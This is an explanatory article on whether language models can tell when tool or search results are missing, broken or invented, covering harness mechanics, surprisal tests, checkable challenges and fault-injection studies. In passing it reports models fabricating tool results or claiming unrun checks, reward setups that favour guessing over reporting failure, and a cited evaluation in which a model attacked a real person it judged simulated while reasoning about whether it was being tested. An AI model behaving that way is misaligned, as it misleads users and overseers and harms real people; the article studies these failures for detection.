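# Can a language model detect that tool or search results are missing?

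## How tool results reach a language model, and how they go missing

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network only computes these probabilities and has no internet connection, calculator or clock. When a chatbot looks something up, the model generates a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that specifies what outside software should search for, compute or fetch. Another program, the harness, reads the call, runs it and adds the answer, called the tool result, to the model's context, which is the text the network takes in.

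Things can go wrong at each handover. The harness may never run the call. The search may come back empty or broken. The model may generate the text of a result itself and carry on as if a tool had returned it. Sometimes a developer replaces the real tool with a program that makes up plausible results. Whether the model can tell matters to anyone who relies on an answer presented as based on a search. The obvious candidates for a signal are an empty reply, the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of the returned text, and a computation whose answer the model can check. How well any of them can work depends on how a result enters the context.

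### One search, step by step

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained open models to answer questions using a search engine and published the cycle as pseudocode in *Search-R1*. Suppose someone asks for the opening hours of a library in Aldermere, an invented town.

1. The harness gives the model the question and some instructions: reason first, put any search query between two search tags, put the final answer between two answer tags.
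2. The model generates one token at a time, each conditioned on the question and on everything in the text so far. Some of these tokens form the opening search tag and the words "Aldermere library opening hours".
3. After every token, the harness checks whether that token closes a search, closes an answer or ends the text. At the closing search tag it stops the model.
4. The harness cuts the query out of the text and sends it to the search engine, which returns some passages.
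5. The harness pastes the passages into the running text, between tags that mark retrieved information.
6. The model resumes from the longer text. The cycle repeats until the model gives an answer or uses up a fixed budget of actions.

During step 2, the query is still incomplete and the search engine has not received it, so the result cannot influence the query's tokens. A model might predict a failure at this stage, for example because two earlier searches failed or because its instructions list no search tool. But it can only start to detect a missing result from the text that follows the call. The network also does not run during the search, so the model cannot distinguish a search that took fifty milliseconds from one that took an hour unless the harness writes the time into the context.

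Commercial systems follow the same cycle with different markings. In OpenAI's format for its gpt-oss models, each call ends with a special token, which the developer's program uses as the signal to stop the model. The program then puts the result in a new message with the tool's name in its header and sends the whole conversation back as one sequence, including the reasoning that led to the call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that Claude likewise "never runs anything on its own". The developer's code runs the operation, or Anthropic's servers do for web search and a few other tools. With a developer's own tools, the model receives a description of the tool and whatever result comes back, but doesn't see the code that runs in between.

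Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* and OpenAI's function-calling guide both describe an identifier attached to each tool call, which software uses to match the call to its result. The identifier doesn't show how the harness obtained the result.

### Why a model can write the result itself

A language model can predict the text of a tool result as it would any other text. If nothing stops generation at the end of a tool call, a likely continuation is an invented result in the right format with believable contents.

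The *Dummy Agent Library* lesson in a Hugging Face online course includes an example of a made-up tool result. The instructions told a Llama 4 model that it had a weather function and should write a thought, then an action, then an "Observation" containing the action's result. When asked about the weather in London, the model wrote a correct function call, then an observation of partly cloudy skies and 12°C, and then a final answer that repeated both. No weather function had run, because the lesson's code did not yet contain one.

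The format goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted Google's PaLM-540B with worked examples of alternating thoughts, actions and observations. It used six examples for HotpotQA, a set of questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages, and three for the fact-checking set FEVER. In every example an observation follows each search, so a model that continues the pattern will write the observation itself unless something stops it.

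The harness usually intervenes with a stop sequence, a string at which it halts generation. *ReAct 论文注解*, a Chinese annotation of the ReAct paper, gives code in which the harness halts generation at a line break followed by "Observation" and the step number. With a similar stop sequence, the model in the Hugging Face lesson stopped after its tool call.

Stop sequences are fragile because they sit outside the model. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) reports that the Mixtral model handled the standard prompt correctly, while LLaMA3 models kept generating past the word "Observation", probably because they split text into tokens differently. The developers added a prompt variant with the word "Response" and switched stop sequences according to the model. An old format for Claude, which Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* marks as out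 of date, relied on each developer to pass the closing tag of the call as a stop sequence so that Claude would stop and wait for the result. In OpenAI's newer format, the model is trained to emit the stop token itself, but the developer's program still has to act on it.

But a prompt can encourage a model to write tool results itself. The baseline prompt in *DeReAct* (2026) demands exactly one thought and one action per response, yet it also lists executing the action and observing the result among the steps the model should take. The model can't execute the action or observe its result, so the closest it could come to following those steps would be to write an observation.

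A working stop sequence keeps the model from writing a tool result at that one point. It does not train the model to recognise an invented result, so it does not help the model detect one when the stop fails.

### Surprisal, entropy and what training teaches about results

Two quantities describe how a piece of text compares with the model's own predictions. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token before it appeared:

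surprisal = −log₂ p(token | text so far)

Entropy is the surprisal that the model expects of the next token, averaged over its own predictions:

entropy = −Σ p(v | text so far) · log₂ p(v | text so far), summed over every possible token v

Suppose that after "The weather is" only three tokens are possible, and the model gives "sunny" a probability of 1/2 and "cloudy" and "wet" 1/4 each. Their surprisals are 1, 2 and 2 bits, and the entropy is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits, so the surprisal of "wet" is only half a bit above the entropy. If the probabilities are instead 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy falls to about 0.16 bits and the surprisal of "wet" rises to about 6.6 bits, some 6.5 above the entropy. When a program draws tokens at random from the model's own probabilities, their surprisal equals the entropy on average, by definition, but this need not hold for text from elsewhere.

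The standard training loss for a language model is the sum of surprisals over the training text, so training lowers the surprisal of the kinds of text that the loss covers. Some developers include tool results in the loss, and others leave them out.

Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller PaLM models on 3,000 successful runs to generate whole trajectories, which included observations as well as thoughts and actions. This in effect trained the models to write Wikipedia results themselves.

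Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, also included tool results in the training loss. They had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, insert candidate calls to a search engine, a calculator and three other tools into web text. They ran the calls, kept the helpful ones and fine-tuned the model on the text with those calls and their results added. When the fine-tuned model generates an arrow token, which marks where a result belongs, the harness interrupts generation and inserts the tool's response.

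Their filter removed every call that returned an empty result, so the fine-tuning text contained no examples of what a sensible writer does after one. For each call, they computed L⁺, the model's weighted surprisal on the text after the call, given both the call and its result. They compared it with L⁻, the smaller of the surprisal with no call and the surprisal with the call but an empty result, and kept the call only if L⁻ − L⁺ reached a threshold. When a call really did return an empty string, L⁺ equals the second of those surprisals. L⁻ can't be larger than that, so the difference is zero or negative and the call fails any positive threshold.

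Useless results could pass the filter. For a web page headed "Catch this fast train to success!", the search tool returned a passage about a 1971 hit single, and the call still scored 0.92, above a threshold of 0.5. Schick and colleagues suggest that some noise of this sort is useful because it teaches the model not to follow every result blindly. They report no test of this idea, which concerns irrelevant results rather than missing ones.

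Jin and colleagues exclude search results from the loss in their reinforcement learning. Each token carries an indicator that equals 1 if the model generated it and 0 if the search engine supplied it, and only tokens with a 1 count towards the objective. They apply the same mask to the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. They do this to keep training stable, because optimising the model on retrieved text can have unintended effects. *R1-Searcher* (2025) also masks results, because the model is not meant to generate the documents, and *MaskSearch* (2025) extends the mask to supervised fine-tuning. The model is not trained to predict masked results, but they still influence everything it generates after them.

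The mask removes practice at writing search results, but the model keeps whatever skill it acquired from earlier training on documents. The mask also does not teach the model to tell real results from invented ones. That would require training on both kinds, with a reward that depends on the model treating them differently, and none of these procedures does this. In the scheme of Jin and colleagues, the tokens of an invented passage count in full because the model wrote them, so the algorithm would reinforce them whenever the final answer was right. Where the mask follows the document tags, as in *R1-Searcher*, an invented passage inside the tags would presumably be neither rewarded nor punished.

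*R-Search* (2025) masks the retrieved documents but trains the model on the "evidence" it writes from them, to improve how it uses what it finds. A model can therefore learn to write fluent accounts of search results without learning to produce the results themselves.

### Four cases

The same query can have different outcomes. The table uses the invented library again, and its last column is a mock transcript of what follows the call.

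| Case | What happened outside the model | Text after the call "search: Aldermere library opening hours" |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Nothing ran | The harness never ran the search; the model wrote a result or claimed one | "Result: Mon–Sat, 9:00–17:00. Answer: According to the library's site, it opens at nine." |
| (b) Truthful empty result | The search ran and the index holds no such page | "Result: 0 pages match your query." |
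| (c) Tool failed, signalled | The search server did not respond in time | "Result: Error, request timed out." |
| (c) Tool failed, silent | The search tool fetched a cookie notice in place of the page | "Result: status OK. We value your privacy. Accept all cookies?" |
| (d) Someone else invented the result | A stand-in program composed a plausible reply | "Result: Mon–Sat, 9:00–17:00." |

The opening hours in (a) and (d) are identical, and a working search could have returned them too, so a model cannot distinguish the three cases by content alone. The cases differ in where the tokens came from. In (a) they are on-policy, meaning that the model itself generated them in the present context, while in (d) they came from outside, as a real result does. A model that could perfectly recognise its own tokens would detect (a), but that ability would not help it detect (d).

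Case (a) can also occur without a result block, when the model claims in its answer that it searched. If a harness ends the episode before the action runs, the result is also missing, and the model can make one up.

In case (b), the tool call succeeds even though the reply is empty. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a search for "Adam Clayton Powell" returns a message that the page could not be found and a list of similar titles, and the next action searches for one of them, the film. A detector that flagged every empty reply would raise a false alarm here. Empty replies still matter to the outcome. In a hand-labelled sample of ReAct's wrong answers on HotpotQA, searches that returned nothing or no useful information accounted for 23%.

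In case (c), the harness often detects that something broke and can report it through the interface, for example with Anthropic's is_error field. A silent failure arrives through the same channel as a success, with the field unset, so the model can judge only from the content. A missing result doesn't prove that a call failed, either. When Claude calls one of Anthropic's own tools and one of the developer's tools together, Anthropic runs its own tool only after the developer returns a result, so until then the conversation correctly contains a call with no result.

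Case (d) covers simulated tools, often language models themselves, which invent results. In a simple example from the Hugging Face lesson, after adding the stop sequence, the lesson defines a weather function that returns "sunny with low temperatures" for any city, and the model reports this as London's weather. The model had little reason to doubt the result, since it was plausible and the instructions had said that an observation is "the source of truth".

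A tool result is fabricated if no tool produced it, even if the text presents it as a tool's output. A result can therefore be real when the tool is itself a language model. Two of the tools that Schick and colleagues used, for question answering and translation, were language models, and they returned exactly the outputs requested.

Authorship labels are also unreliable, because other software may have written text labelled as the model's. When a developer forces Claude to use a tool, the provider writes ("prefills") the start of Claude's reply, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*. In the scheme of Jin and colleagues, if the model generates neither a search nor an answer, the harness adds a first-person correction to the model's text: "My action is not correct. Let me rethink."

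### Noticing, reporting and recovering

A model notices a missing result if its later text, actions or internal activity depends on the result being missing. It reports the missing result if it tells the user about it. It recovers if it gets the information another way, for example by retrying the search or using a different source.

A model can easily detect that a result is missing without telling the user. Suppose the Aldermere search times out and the model's reasoning reads "The search failed, but libraries usually open at nine", but its answer to the user is "The library opens at nine." Someone who reads only the answer will conclude that the model missed the failure. Reading only the reasoning is also misleading, because it doesn't show that the answer left the failure out.

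A fallback can also hide a failed search. Yao and colleagues tried one for HotpotQA in which, if seven steps of searching produced no answer, the system took a majority vote among answers the model had generated from memory. That raised the share of exactly correct answers from 27.4% with search alone to 35.1% (voting from memory alone reached 33.4%). Scoring compares the final answer with a reference, so an answer counts the same whether it came from memory or Wikipedia, and the system doesn't have to report which source it used.

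The reward that Jin and colleagues used in training has the same flaw, which matters more here because the model learns from the reward. The reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference. A truthful report that the search returned nothing scores zero, like any wrong answer, while a guess sometimes gets full marks. With this reward alone, a model that notices a failed search does better by guessing than by reporting the failure.

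Developers can ask for different behavior in the instructions. A sample prompt from OpenAI for programs that call several tools allows one retry after a transient failure. If a required result is still missing, the program must return a clear, structured failure.

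## What each proposed signal can show in principle

Detecting a missing result means choosing between hypotheses about where a piece of text came from. A working tool may have returned it, or a broken one, or a language model may have made it up. A signal helps only if it is more common under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of a missing result after the signal = odds before × P(signal | missing) / P(signal | real)

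The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of ten multiplies the odds by ten, while a ratio of one leaves them unchanged, even if the signal looks striking.

The UK AI Security Institute found that a model relied on evidence with a ratio of about one. During a cyber evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack the maintainer of a public software project, a real person whom it described as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with simulated tools and examined the model's reasons. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant. The researchers count this inference as invalid because a human who codes with such an assistant would have the same file.

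### Empty replies

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of search tools are broken and always return nothing, while working tools return nothing for 10% of queries. If 1,000 tools each receive one query, the 20 broken ones return nothing, and so do 98 of the 980 working ones. Only 20 of the 118 empty replies, about 17%, come from a broken tool:

P(broken | empty) = (0.02 × 1) / (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.17

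The empty reply raises the odds of a fault tenfold, but a model that reported a broken search on this evidence would still be wrong five times out of six.

An empty reply is much stronger evidence of a broken tool when the query is one that a working tool almost always answers. Suppose a working tool returns nothing for "Paris" only 0.1% of the time. Then about one of the 980 working tools returns nothing, along with all 20 broken ones, so a tool that returns nothing is about 95% likely to be broken. If a search for the library in Aldermere returns nothing, a model can search for "Paris" as a control. If that search returns pages, the index probably has no page on the library.

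Rephrasing the original query is a poor substitute, because a working tool with no page on Aldermere will probably return nothing for the second wording either. If a working tool had an independent 10% chance of returning nothing for each query, three empty replies would be as informative as a single one that a working tool had a 0.1% chance of giving. But suppose that a working tool, having returned nothing once, has an 80% chance of returning nothing again. The second empty reply then raises the probability of a fault only from 17% to 20%.

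The answer also depends on how common faults are, and a model in an unfamiliar deployment lacks that information. If only one tool in a thousand is broken, even an empty reply to "Paris" leaves the probability of a fault at about 50%. Faults can also be intermittent, and if one affects a random half of all queries, a full reply to the control query only halves the odds that the tool is faulty.

The test cannot detect a tool that invents text. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (2026) trains agents in environments that a language model simulates, and includes the simulator's prompt. The simulator receives the conversation history and the agent's tool call. If the call is malformed or names a tool that doesn't exist, the simulator must write an error message. Otherwise it must write realistic output with "concrete, specific data". So neither a full reply nor an error message shows that a real tool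 ran. If 1% of tools were simulators of this kind, a full reply to "Paris" would leave the probability that the tool is a simulator at about 1%.

A nonsense query might be a stronger signal. Suppose a real search engine returns text for 5% of random 30-letter strings, while a simulator told to be concrete does so for 50%. Getting text in reply to such a string then raises the probability of a simulator from 1% to about 9%. But some search engines rank passages by similarity and return the closest ones however poor the match, so a full reply to nonsense is normal for them.

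### The surprisal test

If the model wrote the supposed result itself, it generated every token from its own probabilities, which leaves a statistical trace. Comparing surprisal with entropy along the text tests for this trace.

The calculation assumes that the program sampled at temperature 1. Temperature adjusts the model's probabilities before the program picks a token. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, and lower values favour the most likely tokens. The calculation uses natural logarithms, so surprisal is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

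1. At each position n, take the surprisal Sₙ of the token that appeared and the entropy Hₙ of the model's prediction just before it. Let Xₙ = Sₙ − Hₙ.
2. If the program drew the token from that prediction, Xₙ averages zero whatever text came before. This follows from the definition of entropy.
3. Average over all N tokens to get the gap, D = (1/N) Σ Xₙ. For the model's own text, D also averages zero.
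4. Each token depends on earlier ones, so the Xₙ are not independent. But Xₙ averages zero given everything before position n, so the product of Xₙ with any earlier Xₘ averages zero as well. The cross terms in the variance vanish, and the variances add up as they would for independent draws. If σ is the typical standard deviation for one token, the standard deviation of D is σ/√N.
5. Compute z = D√N/σ, the number of standard deviations between the text and what the model's own text should give on average.

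Mathematicians call the running total of the Xₙ a martingale. It behaves like a gambler's winnings in a series of fair bets, where earlier bets may influence the size of the next bet but not its average outcome. The spread σ comes from the same predictions as the entropy. *LogitScope* (2026), which describes software for analysing uncertainty in language models, calls the variance of surprisal at a single position varentropy.

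For illustration, suppose the gap is 0.4 nats and σ is 1.5. With 200 tokens, z is 0.4 × √200 / 1.5, or about 3.8. If D roughly follows a normal distribution, the model's own text would stray this far about once in 6,000 times. With 20 tokens, which is more than the line "Mon–Sat, 9:00–17:00" contains, z is only about 1.2, and the model's own text would stray that far nearly a quarter of the time.

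*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that the mean surprisal of a long generated text converges to its mean entropy, without assuming that tokens are independent. It also applies Chebyshev's inequality, which doesn't assume a normal distribution but gives looser limits. With the illustrative numbers, the inequality caps the chance of a deviation that large at 7% for 200 tokens and 70% for 20.

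Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, proved that the probability of any given deviation falls exponentially with the length of the text. Their bound is very conservative because it holds for every model with a given vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a deviation of 0.4 nats, the bound drops below 5% only at about 400,000 tokens. Search results are much shorter than that, so experiments have to establish whether the test is reliable on them.

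### What happens when someone else wrote the text

Call the model A and the other writer B, who may be a person, a program or another model. Over a long text, the gap under A approaches the average, position by position, of

KL(B‖A) + H(B) − H(A)

Here H is entropy, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much B's probabilities differ from A's. KL is never negative, but if B's output is more predictable than A's, H(B) − H(A) is negative and can cancel KL.

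In the earlier weather example, for example, the model gave "sunny" a probability of 1/2 and "cloudy" and "wet" 1/4 each, for an entropy of 1.5 bits. A writer who picks "sunny" half the time and "cloudy" the other half also produces an average surprisal of 1.5 bits, so the gap is zero even though this writer never uses "wet". Radvand and colleagues exclude such writers by assumption, because their guarantee against false attribution covers only sources whose average surprisal differs from the model's entropy by some minimum amount.

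They start by assuming that someone else wrote the text, and attribute it to the model only if the gap is close enough to zero. They chose this default to protect people from false accusations of using AI. It also suits tool results if most are real. Suppose real results centre on a gap of 0.4 nats with the same spread as before, and a developer attributes everything below 0.2 to the model. With 200 tokens, the test misjudges about 3% of real results and about 3% of invented ones. With 20 tokens, it misjudges about 28% of each.

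The problem with empty replies also applies to this test, even with a 3% error rate. If the model invented only 1% of the results, about three quarters of the 200-token results the test flagged would be real.

Experiments on ordinary writing give some idea of how well the comparison works. Radvand and colleagues had models continue human-written news, Wikipedia passages and stories from the first 30 tokens to 300 tokens. They set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged at most 1% of human texts. On news, it detected 97% to 100% of the continuations, depending on the model. On Wikipedia passages, which look more like search results, it detected 96% for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters but only 72% for Qwen with 32 billion. Factual subjects leave less room for choice, so human and model continuations look more alike. Performance mostly levelled off between 30 and 150 tokens, typically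 at 50 to 100 for Wikipedia passages.

*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested a closely related score, which subtracts surprisal from entropy, the reverse of D, and divides by the standard deviation. Each method was measured by how often it ranked a random machine-written text above a random human-written one, where 0.5 is chance. Across five models, likelihood alone averaged 0.87, entropy alone 0.50 and the combined score 0.99. Low surprisal alone is therefore weaker evidence of machine writing than surprisal that matches the entropy, because text on some subjects is easier to predict, whoever writes it. *FIBER* (2026) still uses this score as its main signal from the text.

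The thresholds don't carry over from one version to the other, though. Bao and colleagues report scores of about 3 for machine-written text and about 0 for human text, whereas the derivation gives a score of 0 for a model's own text. Anyone using either version would have to calibrate its threshold on text produced and scored under the same settings.

### Where the surprisal test fails

Boilerplate and memorised text give almost no evidence of whether they came from a web server or from the model. When the model is nearly certain of every next token, surprisal and entropy are both close to zero, and so is the gap between them. Suppose 150 of the 200 tokens in a result are field names, punctuation and a standard copyright notice, and only the other 50 have a gap of 0.4 nats. Then z is about 1.9, the value for a 50-token text, instead of the 3.8 it would be if all 200 tokens had that gap. A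 real Wikipedia passage that the model has memorised could look just like text the model generated itself.

Low-temperature sampling pushes the gap below zero. In the weather example, a program that always picks the most likely token produces "sunny" every time, with a surprisal of 1 bit against an entropy of 1.5. A test that requires the gap to be near zero on both sides would fail to attribute this text to the model. Radvand and colleagues also describe a one-sided version, which attributes any text whose gap is below the threshold to the model. This version correctly identifies the low-temperature text, but it also misattributes any real result whose surprisal is lower than the entropy. A developer who knows the temperature can instead apply it to the probabilities before computing surprisal and entropy.

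If a different model invented the text, the agent's surprisal can exceed its entropy, as it can for a real result, so a gap doesn't distinguish a simulated tool from a working one. If the simulator is closely related to the agent, or is the same model with a different prompt, the gap may shrink and the result may look like the agent's own text. Related models are hard to tell apart even when all candidates are available. In a different test, which compares a text's surprisal under several models, Radvand and colleagues failed to recognise 14% of Llama 3's news texts when Llama 2 was among the alternatives. They had no such misses with Llama 2's texts.

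A true result can also be surprising. If the Aldermere library really opens from 11:40 to 16:10, those digits will have high surprisal, as they would if they came from a faulty database. A large gap is evidence that the model didn't write the text, but not that the text is true or false.

The harness usually doesn't need the test, because it can record which tokens it inserted and which the model generated. To run it, an outside investigator with only a transcript would need the model's probability for every token of the result. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) reports that OpenAI and DeepSeek gave users the log-probabilities of only the 20 likeliest tokens at each position, and only along the sequence that the model selected, which doesn't include a result that came from outside.

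The cut-off at 20 tokens also makes the computed entropy too low. Suppose 5% of the probability at some position lies outside the top 20, spread evenly over 1,000 tokens. Treating those tokens as one removes about 0.35 nats of entropy, almost as much as the gap in the example. The loss is usually smaller, but it always inflates the gap and makes the model's own text look more foreign.

Radvand and colleagues note that the interface for Claude returned no log-probabilities. In that case, an investigator can estimate them by repeatedly sampling the next token. About 1,000 samples per position nearly matched the exact probabilities in most of their tests, so a 200-token result would need about 200,000 samples. Scoring the text with a different model takes less computation but is less reliable. With a small substitute model and a 5% false-alarm rate, their test detected 91% of texts that open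 models without chat training had generated by always choosing the most likely token, but only 54% of texts that the same models had generated by sampling.

The context of the model that receives the result contains only the tokens, not the probabilities the model assigned to them. If a user asks how surprising a result was, the model generates an answer as it would to any other question, and nothing ensures that the answer matches those probabilities.

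Some surprise may still persist, because the network can draw on its internal activity from earlier positions. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found an internal representation of how unlikely the latest token was, and measured lower entropy when models continued their own text. But a model used a different mechanism to report whether someone had prefilled its answer, so a statistical difference in the text doesn't guarantee that the model can report it. The paper did not test tool results.

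### Challenges with checkable answers

If a tool runs calculations or code, the model can give it a problem whose answer is hard to invent but easy to check. A correct answer then shows that something computed it. Factoring and hashing both seem suitable, because no one can do much of either in their head.

Suppose the model multiplies two primes, sends the product to the tool and gets the two primes back. The answer is correct, but the model had the primes before the call and could have written the result itself. If the model wrote the primes down while preparing the challenge, a simulator that receives the conversation could also have copied them.

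A random 30-digit number avoids this problem because the model doesn't know its factors. The model can check a proposed pair of factors by long multiplication, or more quickly by comparing remainders. Splitting each number into groups of three digits and adding the groups gives the remainder on division by 999. Alternately adding and subtracting the groups gives the remainder for 1,001. A carelessly invented pair would match both remainders only about once in a million times.

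A more careful invented answer can easily pass the product check. Half of all 30-digit numbers are even, and for any even number N the answer "2 × N/2" has the right product. Nearly nine in ten have a factor below 100, which a model can find by short division. So the check must also require every factor to be prime, which is much harder to verify without a tool. A standard test of whether a 30-digit number is prime takes about 100 squarings of numbers of that size, each with up to 900 single-digit multiplications. The model would probably use a tool for this, and the tool's reply might also be invented. OpenAI's o3 model once claimed to have run a prime-number test that it had not run.

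A user can fix the challenge by picking two secret 15-digit primes and giving the model only their product. The model doesn't know these factors, and multiplication alone is enough to check the answer because the product's only other factors are 1 and itself.

Checking the output of a hash function takes the same calculation as producing it. SHA-256 turns any input into a digest of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. For a new input, the only known way to get the digest is to carry out the calculation, which takes 64 rounds of operations on 32-bit numbers. A model can check that a digest has 64 characters and that all of them are digits or letters from a to f, but an invented string can meet both conditions.

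Some digests, such as those of the empty string and the word "hello", appear widely online. A model may have memorised these and be able to check them, but then it could also write them itself, and so could a simulator. A user who has already computed the digest of a new string can check the result, but the model can't while only the user has the answer.

A correct answer, even to a difficult challenge, shows only that something did the computation. It is not evidence that a search engine also ran, because a simulator might pass calculations to a real interpreter and still invent every web page.

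The result of a check can also be simulated. For example, a program connecting to a website can verify a certificate, a signed statement that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. The signature is quick to verify and practically impossible to forge. But in the simulated cyber tasks that Järviniemi and colleagues ran, Mythos 5 wrongly reasoned in one transcript that a genuine GitHub certificate proved it was talking to the real GitHub. In another excerpt, Opus 5 considered whether the "ok" from the certificate check was made up. Elsewhere, Mythos 5 dismissed the same kind of certificate as part of a simulation.

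Järviniemi and colleagues picked these excerpts for clarity, so the excerpts don't show how common such reasoning is. But Opus 5's doubt was sound, because the cryptography protects the program that performs the verification. The model only reads a line of text about the verification, and a simulator can write that line no matter how strong the signature is.

### The dilemma for search

A search result is usually a fact, and a model can rarely check a fact from memory unless it could also have produced that fact itself. Factoring is different because a proposed answer is easy to check even when it is hard to find. If the model can confirm from memory that Paris is the capital of France, it could have written a search result containing that fact. If it has never come across the opening hours in Aldermere, it usually has nothing to compare the result with.

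The dilemma has an exception. People often recognise a name that they couldn't recall, and a model may likewise recognise a correct answer that it would be unlikely to generate. For such facts, a correct result would be some evidence that the model didn't make it up. But plausible mistakes can also seem familiar, and a correct result could come from another language model that is acting as the tool and has learnt the same fact.

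Some results also contain internal checks. The last digit of a 13-digit ISBN (a book's identifying number) is calculated from the other twelve by a published rule, so an invented ISBN with a random last digit fails the check nine times out of ten. But a model that can use the rule to check an ISBN can also use it to invent one that passes, and the check can't distinguish that ISBN from a real one.

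Asking the same question twice in different words seems more promising. Suppose a real search returns the same opening hours both times in 90% of cases. Suppose also that a model inventing the results, with no memory of its first answer, gives the same hours twice in 30% of cases, because nine to five is a popular guess. Agreement then multiplies the odds that the search was real by three, and disagreement multiplies the odds that the results were invented by seven.

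This works only if whatever invents the results can't see its first answer. A model that writes its own results has the earlier ones in its context, and the simulator in *Democratizing Tool Learning* receives the conversation history. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on language models that simulate environments for agents, includes instructions for grading simulated command-line tools partly on whether their output is coherent with previous tool states and the interaction history. A simulator that does well on this criterion will give answers that agree, so the model can learn little from their agreement.

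Invented replies are harder to keep consistent in long sessions. Ten replies about the same set of files form 45 pairs. If each pair has an independent 1% chance of containing a contradiction, the chance of at least one is about 36%. With 30 replies there are 435 pairs, and the chance rises to nearly 99%. Contradictions might expose a simulated file system, since a real one should report an unchanged file the same way each time. They are much less useful for web searches, because real websites contradict each other too.

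Agreement between results can also indicate a failure when the queries are unrelated. A search tool that returns the same cookie notice for "Paris", "photosynthesis" and the Aldermere library is almost certainly broken. The model can detect this without knowing any of the right answers, as long as it knows that unrelated queries should return different pages.

A user can plant something on the web that the model can check but not invent. For example, the user could put two secret 15-digit primes on a web page and give the model their product and the page's address. If the page comes back with two 15-digit numbers that multiply to the product, someone or something almost certainly read it, because the model could not have produced the primes itself. However, a computer can factor a 30-digit number quickly, so a simulator with a code interpreter might still pass unless the user chose much longer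 primes.

This shows only that the tool reached one page at one moment, and the next search could still fail. Signed receipts, in which a tool's operator vouches for each result, cover every call, but software outside the model has to verify them. To check a single fact, such as a library's opening hours, the user may be able to call the library, provided the model has said where the hours came from.

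The table compares the signals across the four cases. When case (a) leaves no result block, as in the tests in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), there is no text to apply any of these signals to, but the context still shows that there is no result between the call and the answer.

| Case | Empty reply, with a control query | Surprisal compared with entropy | Checkable computation | Consistency across queries |
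|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Nothing ran; the model wrote the result | Little use, as invented results are seldom empty | Can work on a long result at a known temperature, for someone with the probabilities | Exposes a wrong answer if the model can check it; useless if the model knew the answer | Weak, because the model sees its earlier inventions |
| (b) Truthful empty result | A full reply to the control query suggests that the tool works | Too little text | No bearing on the search | Rephrased queries may all come back empty |
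| (c) Tool failed, signalled | Not needed, though a simulator can also write an error message | Too little text | Not needed | A retry may show whether the fault has passed |
| (c) Tool failed, silent | Can catch blank replies; misses a cookie notice | Boilerplate gives a small gap whoever wrote it | Catches a fault in the computing tool, not in the search tool | Identical text for unrelated queries is strong evidence of a fault |
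| (d) Someone else invented the result | Fails if the simulator always returns text | Cannot separate it from a real result | Fails if the simulator can compute or also writes the check | Works only if the simulator cannot see or reproduce its earlier answers |

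## Experiments in which the tool fails

In a fault-injection experiment, researchers break a tool or replace its result and record what the model does next. They know what the tool returned and what it should have returned, so they can tell an invented answer from a correct one, which a reader of an ordinary transcript often can't do.

Some silent failures are harder to notice than others. A null or garbled string in place of a number is visible in the text, but the model still has to interpret it. A plausible wrong number looks like a right one, so the model needs some expectation to compare it with.

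### A broken calculator

In an early experiment, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024, *Tools Fail*) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with a plausible but wrong calculator result. They altered the correct answer by changing a digit, adding or removing digits, or flipping the sign, so that (2 + 3) × 5 might come back as 21, 205 or −25. With the broken calculator, accuracy was up to 47% lower than with no tool. The models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification for it.

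It helped to give the models a short warning that the tool can be wrong, along with an instruction to verify its output. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%. Confidence scores and a checklist (sign, size, last digit, all digits) also helped most models, though no single cue was best for all of them.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether the models could notice errors without having to correct them. They mixed the 300 wrong results with 300 right ones and asked the models only to accept or reject each result, so accepting everything would score 50%. With no warning and no step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 scored 92%, and Command-R, the weakest model, scored 62%. The larger models rejected most wrong results even on problems that they had failed to solve themselves. A model can thus sometimes detect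 a wrong value without being able to produce the right one, perhaps because the sign or last digit is visibly wrong. The test also showed that warnings made the smaller models reject many correct results.

Wrong results are easier to detect in arithmetic because a model can estimate the answer. Asking the model to accept or reject a result also suggests that the result may be wrong. Later experiments use values that the model can't estimate, or place the fault in the middle of a longer task where nobody asks whether the result is right.

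### Results with no usable value

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems, such as a bank's accounts or a warehouse's stock. The questions cover 16 domains and eight types of failure, with eight questions for each combination. Each question asks for an exact value that only the tool could supply. The model must call the tool on its first turn, may call it again on the next two, and cannot call it after that. Every call returns the same unusable result, so retrying doesn't help, and the model should report that the lookup failed.

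The main model was Google's gemini-2.5-flash. Its system prompt, written like a deployed product's, told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The larger gemini-2.5-pro sorted the responses into four groups. Suppose a user asks for the balance of account ACCT-88213-K, and the tool returns a success status with the string "#Zx!!" instead of a balance.

- An honest report withholds the balance and blames the unreadable result.
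- An unfaithful refusal also withholds it but gives a false reason, for example that the assistant can't access account balances, when that is exactly what the tool is for.
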